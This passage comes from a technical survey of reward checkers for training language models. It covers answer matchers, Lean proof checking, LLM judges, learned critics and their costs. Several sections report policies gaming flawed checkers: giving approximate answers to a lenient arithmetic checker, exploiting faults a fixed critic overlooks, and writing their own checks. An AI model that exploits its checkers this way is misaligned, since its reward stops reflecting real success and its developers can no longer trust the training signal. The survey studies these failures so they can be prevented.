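An important strength of the audit is that most of the outputs came from policies trained against these checkers, where exploits should be most common. But the outputs answered claims held out from training, so the audit would have missed an exploit specific to one training claim. With two errors among 101 acceptances, the true share of accepted outputs that are invalid could plausibly be as high as 7%. A second auditor would have made the result more convincing.

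### Good checks, faulty combination

The formula that turned the checks into a reward had a flaw that the audit did not cover. Zouak and colleagues compared an outcome-only reward with one that gave partial credit. For the false claim that every prime is odd, the printed formulas give these rewards:

| Answer | Prime? | Not odd? | Valid counterexample? | Outcome-only reward | Partial-credit reward |
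|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | 0 | 0.35 |
| "None" | – | – | No | 0 | −0.20 |

The outcome-only reward gives full credit to 4, which is not prime, because the formula ignores the remaining hypotheses. The program checks every link correctly, but the reward doesn't require all the links to hold. This kind of invalid answer made up about 6% of test outputs before reinforcement learning and 9–11% after it. The reported test scores used the strict rule, so they don't count these answers as successes.

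The two rewards gave similar success rates on false claims, 46% for outcome-only and 49% for partial credit. But the model trained with the outcome-only reward recognized 66% of true theorems as true, while the one trained with partial credit recognized 33%. Partial credit taught the model to attempt a counterexample even when none existed, because a wrong attempt such as 3 earned 0.35 and "None" lost 0.20. Ma and colleagues' obligation-based reward avoids this problem because their tasks always ask for a program.

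### A learned critic chooses what to test

Some outputs have to meet so many conditions that checking them all is impractical. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 facts, and a program can receive an unlimited number of inputs. Because one failed condition is enough to reject an output, *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to find one. The critic reads an output and proposes its most likely fault, such as a false claim or an input that will make a program fail. An external check then tests whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets the reward. Otherwise, the reward goes to the policy, the model that produced the output.

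If one fact out of 30 is wrong, a critic that picks one fact at random will find it only 3% of the time. A useful critic has to do much better, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it finds a fault in 40% of invalid outputs, and the external check makes no mistakes. The false acceptance rate is 60%, so the difference J between the average rewards of valid and invalid outputs is 0.4. Training still moves in the right direction, unless the policy learns which faults the critic misses.

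To see whether that happens, Wu and colleagues compared a critic that kept learning with one that stayed fixed. This table shows the results for biographies written by a 4B Qwen model:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62% |
| Random verdicts in place of the external check | 19.8 | 12.8 | 61% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
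| Critic trained alongside the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 82% |

The fixed critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, but partly because the policy wrote fewer facts. With the trained critic, the policy stated more correct facts than before training. In programming, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34% for the fixed critic but stayed above 39% for the trained critic.

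Targeted checking can also match exhaustive checking. An 8B model got 88.9% of facts right after RLAC training and 86.7% after training in which the external check examined every fact. RLAC used about 77,000 checks, while the exhaustive method used about 439,000. The gains in programming were smaller. RLAC raised one base model's average score from 50.8 to 53.2, while training on a fixed collection of tests raised it to 52.3.

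The external check is not fully independent of language models. For biographies, it relies partly on them to test whether the critic's claim appears in the text and then to compare the claim with Wikipedia. For programming, a 7B model wrote the reference solutions, and the team kept those that passed the existing tests. The check runs the critic's input on both the reference solution and the program under review, and counts any difference in output as a fault.

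That last step could let the critic earn false rewards. If a task concerns only positive numbers, two correct programs may respond differently to −1. A critic that proposes −1 would win against a correct program unless something first checks that the task allows this input.

### Formal checks inside the reasoning

Formal checks can also give a model feedback while it is still reasoning. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a step in ordinary language, translate it into code, run the code, and read the result before continuing.

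For example, suppose Alice scores higher than Bob and Charlie, and Diana scores higher than Charlie. A model reasoning in words concluded that Diana scores higher than Bob. A solver can find one set of scores that fits the facts with Diana ahead of Bob and another with Bob ahead of Diana, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Cao and colleagues translated existing chains of reasoning into formal checks, which disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with correct final answers and 52.4% in chains with wrong ones. The 39.3% figure suggests that answer matching rewards a lot of bad reasoning. But some of the disproved steps may be sound steps that a model translated badly, which would also help explain why the two figures are so close.

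The policy writes its own checks, so it can translate a step wrongly or test something trivial. The reward does little to prevent this because it depends on the final answer, the format and the number of tool calls, not on whether the formal checks succeeded. A policy can therefore get full reward with a disproved step in its chain, but it has no direct incentive to write empty checks, since passing them adds no reward.

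A 7B model trained with the checks averaged 51.9 across six benchmarks, compared with 37.0 for one trained on the same data without them. Most of this gap had already appeared after supervised training, when the scores were 49.8 and 36.3.

Access to code probably explains much of the gain. SimpleTIR, a method that uses code mainly to calculate, averaged 49.4. It scored 41.0 on a 2024 mathematics competition, about twice the score of the policy with formal checks.

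Requiring a formal check at every step can lower a model's mathematics scores. In an early version of Cao and colleagues' system, every step had to end with a verdict such as "proved", and the model began guessing sums and using a solver to confirm them instead of calculating them directly. When they let the model calculate freely and use formal checks only where they helped, its mathematics scores rose substantially and its logical reasoning did not get worse.

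### When the checker gets the wrong question

These designs all depend on a model giving the program the right thing to check, and Yin argues that failures come from this step. In Yin's mathematics system, a language model splits a problem into subproblems and solves them, a program verifies the solutions, and the model combines them into an answer.

The program gave the right verdict on all 42 of its own test cases. But the complete system solved only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same language model working alone solved all 20 every time. Yin traces the failures to what the program received:

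- The model chose a wrong subproblem, so the program confirmed the right answer to the wrong question.
- The model changed the result when combining verified parts, after the program had finished checking them.
- The model stated the condition that its own answer had to meet.

In one case, the combined answer gave a range of −1 to 1, but the correct range was 0 to 1. No check of the separate steps could have caught this error, but a later check of the final answer did.

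This is a small test by one researcher, and the model alone left no room for improvement, so the combined system could only match or lower its accuracy. The test shows that checking a checker separately can miss most of what goes wrong in the complete system, but not that combined checkers usually reduce accuracy. Developers also need to run the complete system on outputs they know to be invalid, including ones with a requirement missing or a result altered after checking.

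The other designs have similar faults. FormalJudge's date rule checks the wrong condition for the Paris trip. Zouak and colleagues' outcome-only reward combines correct checks incorrectly. Cao and colleagues' policy writes the conditions for its own steps.

One remedy is to take the checker's inputs from a source that the model doesn't control. In a study with fictional patients, Yin wrote a rule that looked for missing information in the case record and flagged confident diagnoses that lacked support. The model could not have avoided a flag by claiming to have enough information. After calibration, the rule found all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct, and raised no false alarms. Three cases are too few to estimate how well the rule would work elsewhere.

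The next table compares the designs.

| Design | What must be trusted | Main source of error | Can the policy influence the learned part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | The matcher, plus the reward model when all answers get the same verdict | Correct answers that the matcher rejects | Yes, through how it writes its answers |
| FormalJudge | The questions, the extracted facts and the formulas | Missing requirements and wrongly extracted facts | Yes, because a model reads the agent's output |
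| Model-written checkers | Each program and the formula for the reward | Faults in individual programs or in how the reward combines their results | No, because the model finishes before training starts |
| RLAC | The critic's choice of fault and the external check | Faults that the critic never proposes | Yes, by making mistakes that the critic overlooks |
| Interleaved checks | The policy's translations and the final answer matcher | Checks that don't match the reasoning | Yes, because the policy writes the checks |

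Checking programs written by a model offer the best protection against a policy that learns to mislead a model. Freezing the model that evaluates outputs isn't enough. Wu and colleagues' critic was fixed, but it still evaluated each output, and the policy learned to produce outputs that fooled it. Gemini wrote its checkers without access to the policy's outputs, so the policy could exploit only the finished programs, which people can examine and repair.

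Ma and colleagues' integrity audit protects a specification in a similar way, by comparing it with a copy fixed before the policy starts. This works only if someone can write the checker in advance. FormalJudge can handle new requests from users, but a model has to decide what to check for each one.

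## What does each kind of checker cost in training?

A checker's mistakes waste part of the training signal, its checks take computing time, and people have to write and maintain whatever it compares outputs with. The choice of checker also limits which tasks a model can train on.

### How much signal do mistakes cost?

Recall that J is the difference between the average rewards of valid and invalid answers. If a checker accepts a share t of valid answers and a share f of invalid ones, this reward gap is

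t − f.

A strict program with t = 0.86 and f = 0.01 has a gap of 0.85, and a more lenient judge with t = 0.95 and f = 0.15 has a gap of 0.80.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the effect of such a gap when the checker's mistakes are random. In its theory, training with any gap above zero eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect checker, but the number of steps grows roughly as 1/(t − f). Training with the program would take about 18% more steps than with a perfect checker, and training with the judge 25% more.

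When training steps are limited, the kind of mistake a checker makes also affects the model's score. In experiments by Rad and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarize, a model trained with clean rewards scored 20.8 on programming problems. With a gap of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most mistakes were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

The two gaps also look less alike once GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If q is the share of all answers that the checker accepts, the gap in advantage between valid and invalid answers is

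(t − f) / √(q(1 − q)).

The table applies this formula to the program and the judge.

| Share of the policy's answers that are valid | Program | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The program gives a much stronger signal than the judge on problems that the policy rarely solves. When only 1% of answers are valid, about 16 of every 17 answers that the judge accepts are invalid. The judge does better on problems that the policy nearly always solves, because the program's false rejections are the main source of noise there.

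The formula describes averages over large groups. In a group of eight invalid answers, the judge accepts at least one 73% of the time, compared with 8% for the program. When a checker accepts an invalid answer, GRPO reinforces it unless the checker accepted all eight. These updates roughly cancel out over many groups only if the mistakes are random.

### Why the gap can mislead

Random mistakes by a checker can do little damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8B Qwen model on short Python problems and inverted every test result in randomly chosen groups of answers. With 20% of groups inverted, the model's score late in training was within one point of the 89% it reached with correct results, although the margin of error allows for a loss of about three points.

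Inverting the results of individual answers did more harm than inverting those of whole groups, even at a rate of 10%. The model's best score was 86.4% with individual answers inverted and 89.1% with whole groups inverted. An inverted group pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction, but correct groups outnumber inverted ones. Individual errors change which answers look best within a group.

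Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with a judge that read the code and predicted which tests would pass. With a 30B judge, the model's best score was 87.1%. With a 4B judge, its score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%. Both judges had recall above 90%, so accepting most valid outputs does not by itself make a judge useful, though there was only one run per judge.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the reassuring results from random flips. They point out that rule-based checkers are usually deterministic, so they repeat the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were.

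A checker that makes fewer mistakes can still train a worse model. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic checker that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one. The policy learned to give approximate answers, f rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, and progress stalled. They then made the checker accept approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This lowered f at the start, but the trained models were worse, probably because the policy learned to miss in one direction.

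Learned checkers also get worse as the policy changes. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. When they used the best predictor in training, its f rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250. If f for the judge in the first example rose from 0.15 to 0.29 with t unchanged, the judge's gap would shrink from 0.80 to 0.66.

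False rejections can be concentrated on the hardest problems, where reward is most useful to the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. With t = 0.51 and f = 0.01, the gap on the hard problems would be 0.50, so the policy would need twice as many steps to learn them.

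*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss for a common answer matcher. Of 226,000 answers that the matcher rejected, 38.5% were correct, and these most often differed from the reference answer in language, formatting or notation. Early in one training run, the matcher found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, while language models that rechecked the answers found none for 35%. The policy therefore learned nothing from about 15% of its problems, even though it had solved each of them at least once.

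Developers can correct for a checker's known error rates. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimate t and f from a small labeled sample and adjust the updates to match. With one reward model for code, this raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5%, but a small Llama model gained only 0.1 points. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training only on rejected answers when a checker's rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not.

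If a perfect checker exists but takes a lot of resources to run, a third option is to use it only occasionally. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every ten steps mostly kept runs from stalling, but preventing a collapse required using one every second step.

### Computing time

An answer matcher takes almost no time, but Lean has to load a library and check the proof. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that loading the library, Mathlib, once and reusing it saves about 10 seconds per check. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a Lean checking service, reports that a typical check then takes well under a second. Rejecting placeholders, unsound axioms and altered theorems adds little time, so there is no good reason to skip those checks.

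The number of proofs a server can check per second depends heavily on the proofs. Kimina is a widely used server for checking Lean proofs in bulk.

| Test, with 64 workers or cores | Proofs checked per second |
|---|---|
| Kimina, as cited in *Isabelle Pool Server* | About 20 |
| Kimina, on proofs from a public dataset | 6.1 |
| Milikic and colleagues' system, on the same proofs | 5.6 |
| Their system in training, with a 60-second limit | 2.4 |
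| Their system on attempts by three public provers, with a 180-second limit | 0.8 |

The hardware also differs, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems. They do suggest that a developer should measure speed on the policy's own attempts, which can take much longer to check than finished proofs. *Isabelle Pool Server* (2026) reports similar speeds for Isabelle, another proof assistant. The median time for one call rose only from 0.41 to 0.52 seconds as the number of workers grew from 1 to 32.

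Slow checks hold up training when the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the policy have to wait for rewards. In Milikic and colleagues' setup, eight GPUs produced 1,024 proofs per step, and checking them in Lean took about 420 of the step's 1,050 seconds. Agents that revise their work need even more checks. For example, Ma and colleagues' Dafny agent could take up to 20 turns on each attempt.

Milikic and colleagues therefore compared several models that predict Lean's verdict. The false acceptance rates below come from late in training.

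| Checker | Proofs per second | Agreement with Lean before training | Invalid proofs accepted at step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, 64 workers | 0.8 | – | – |
| Classifier with 0.4 billion parameters | 264 | 59% | 99.6% |
| 8B model that outputs one word | 4.9 | 75% | 74.1% |
| The 8B model, then a 4B model that predicts Lean's feedback | 3.5 | 88% | 28.9% |

The fastest predictor was useless by step 250 because it accepted nearly everything. The slowest predictor ran on a single GPU and was still about four times as fast as Lean.

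The team then ran Lean and the slowest predictor at the same time. When the predictor finished, after about 90 seconds, they kept the verdicts Lean had already returned and used predictions for the rest. This shortened each step by 31%, to 720 seconds. The trained model solved 62.2% of MiniF2F problems on the first attempt, compared with 62.4% after training with Lean alone.

Shortening Lean's time limit worked less well. A limit of 13 seconds per proof also reduced checking to 90 seconds per step, but the trained model solved only 59.8%. Proofs that time out are often valid. When the team rechecked 870 of them with a 10-minute limit, Lean finished checking 797 and accepted 463. A time limit therefore causes false rejections without any error in Lean's checking.

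The compute a language-model judge uses depends mostly on how much it reads and writes. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on science and mathematics answers that averaged 4,553 tokens. It gave the judges either the whole answer or only its final result, and limited their output to either 8 tokens or about 4,000. For 1,024 answers, judges with the shorter limit would write at most about 8,000 tokens in total, while those with the longer limit could write about 4 million, nearly as many as the answers themselves contain.

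Short verdicts can still be accurate. A 9B version of xVerify was 89% accurate when it was given only the final result and wrote at most 8 tokens. But a judge can't check a proof or any other chained condition from the final result alone, because it has to read every step.

A smaller judge also saves time, but a very small one is much less accurate. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a separate benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*, in which judges compare an answer with a reference. Qwen3 models scored 95.8% with 32 billion parameters, 92.0% with 4 billion and 81.1% with 1.7 billion.

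A cascade like Huang and colleagues' also limits how often the judge runs. Theirs added 25.7% to training time, according to Gupta and Joshi, while Xu and colleagues' cascade, with a judge of the same size, added only 6%. The difference is probably because Huang's model writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Xu and colleagues tried a version of their judge that reasons first and found it too slow for training.

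### Human work

Even a simple answer matcher needs careful setup. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four configurations of common matchers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

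Someone has to check the references and tests too. The survey cites evidence that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular programming benchmark, are wrong. For Zhang and colleagues' programming tasks, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the expected false acceptances, so auditors can save effort by finding the worst sets first.

Language models can do some of the repairs. In one study from the survey, an automated process fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. But 61.9% of the repair tests that models wrote in that study rejected the correct program. Keeping repairs this cheap requires a reliable way to catch the bad ones, such as running the known correct program.

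Updating Lean or Mathlib creates more work because a new version can break old proofs. Teams therefore often stay on an old version and keep its bugs, such as the one behind DeepSeek-Prover-V2's false proofs.

A model that predicts Lean's verdicts also depends on the version of Lean. Milikic and colleagues trained theirs on 4.84 million programs labeled by Lean 4.15.0, from January 2025. Relabeling them all with a newer version would take 64 workers between 10 and 67 days, based on the speeds they measured for published proofs and for provers' attempts. They argue that a newer version would not change the nature of the task, so a smaller update might be enough.

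Judges need less programming but more labels. Xu and colleagues had two language models label the data for their judge. A manual review of 200 answers that both models had labeled correct found one error. Li and colleagues had two people annotate each of 3,989 answers and a third review them.

Labels also go out of date because the policy's answers change. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. To estimate an f of 15% to within three percentage points, someone would need to label about 540 invalid answers each time. If a strict program accepts none of 300 invalid answers, its f is probably below 1%.

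### Tasks that a program can't check

A developer who relies on a program may drop every task that the program can't check. Yan, Jiang and colleagues tested a popular answer matcher on four types of answer, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It correctly judged 84% of numbers, 72% of algebraic expressions, 19% of multiple-choice answers and 9% of answers in words. Rejecting every answer would have scored 50%, so the benchmark must have marked the matcher wrong on many answers that it couldn't parse, even when rejecting them would have been right. Qwen3-32B scored over 92% on each type. The benchmark left out proofs and open-ended questions.

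Xu and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on 5,000 problems, all with easily checked answers, and compared it with models trained on 5,000 problems with answers that matchers often grade incorrectly.

| Training problems and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked, program | 53.0% | 72.6% | 38.6% |
| Hard to check, program | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Hard to check, program then small judge | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% |

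Training on easily checked problems made no real difference on MATH, a standard test, but the model did much worse on HardVerify-Math. Part of that gap is probably due to familiarity, because half of HardVerify-Math comes from the same collection as the hard-to-check training problems. Results on AMC, a set of competition problems, varied by model, and a second 7B model, specialized in mathematics, did best there after training on easily checked problems.

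All of these tests are in mathematics, so they can't show whether training only on checkable tasks weakens other abilities, such as writing or giving advice. Training with a faulty checker can weaken other abilities. Gupta and Joshi report that a 3B Llama model's score on a general science test fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with uncorrected errors in the rewards.

Training against a correct program can also make a model's approaches to a task less varied. Rad and colleagues predict from their theory that the policy will concentrate on whichever correct approach it used most at the start. In Milikic and colleagues' run with Lean alone, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 53.8% to 62.4%, but the share solved within 32 attempts fell from 72.8% to 71.3%.

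### A budget for one training run

Milikic and colleagues' measurements make it possible to compare three choices for the same run: Lean alone, their best predictor alone as the judge, or Lean first with the judge for unfinished proofs. The goal is as much progress as 250 steps with a perfect checker would give. The calculation assumes that:

- each step has eight attempts at each of 128 problems, on eight GPUs, and takes 630 seconds before checking
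- checking takes another 420 seconds with Lean alone and 90 seconds with either alternative
- half of the proofs are valid, and Lean accepts no invalid ones but loses 4% of the valid ones to its time limit
- the judge accepts 95% of valid proofs and 28.9% of invalid ones throughout
- in the combined version, Lean decides 43% of both valid and invalid proofs correctly and the judge decides the rest
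- mistakes are random, so the number of steps grows as 1/(t − f).

| | Lean | Judge | Lean first, judge second |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| f | 0 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Reward gap | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Steps needed | 260 | 378 | 310 |
| Seconds per step | 1,050 | 720 | 720 |
| Total hours | 76 | 76 | 62 |
| GPU-hours | 610 | 610 | 500 |

The judge alone makes each step much faster, but its mistakes cancel the time saved. The real outcome would probably be worse, since f would likely rise further without Lean's verdicts to limit it. Combining the judge with Lean saves about 18% compared with Lean alone. The saving may be closer to 31%, because in the actual experiment the combination did almost as well as Lean after the same amount of training.

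If more processors let Lean check each batch in 90 seconds, it would need only 52 hours, less than either alternative. Milikic and colleagues used 64 workers because that was the most they could readily get, while one Lean prover's developers reported using 640 processor cores for checking.

These figures exclude the cost of checking that the formal statements are right, which is the same for all three choices. At 128 new problems per step, 250 steps use 32,000 statements. If a person needs five minutes for each, checking them all would take about 2,700 hours, while checking a sample of 300 would take 25. At assumed prices of $3 per GPU-hour and $100 per hour of expert time, the GPUs would cost $1,500 to $1,800, checking the sample $2,500, and checking every statement about $267,000.
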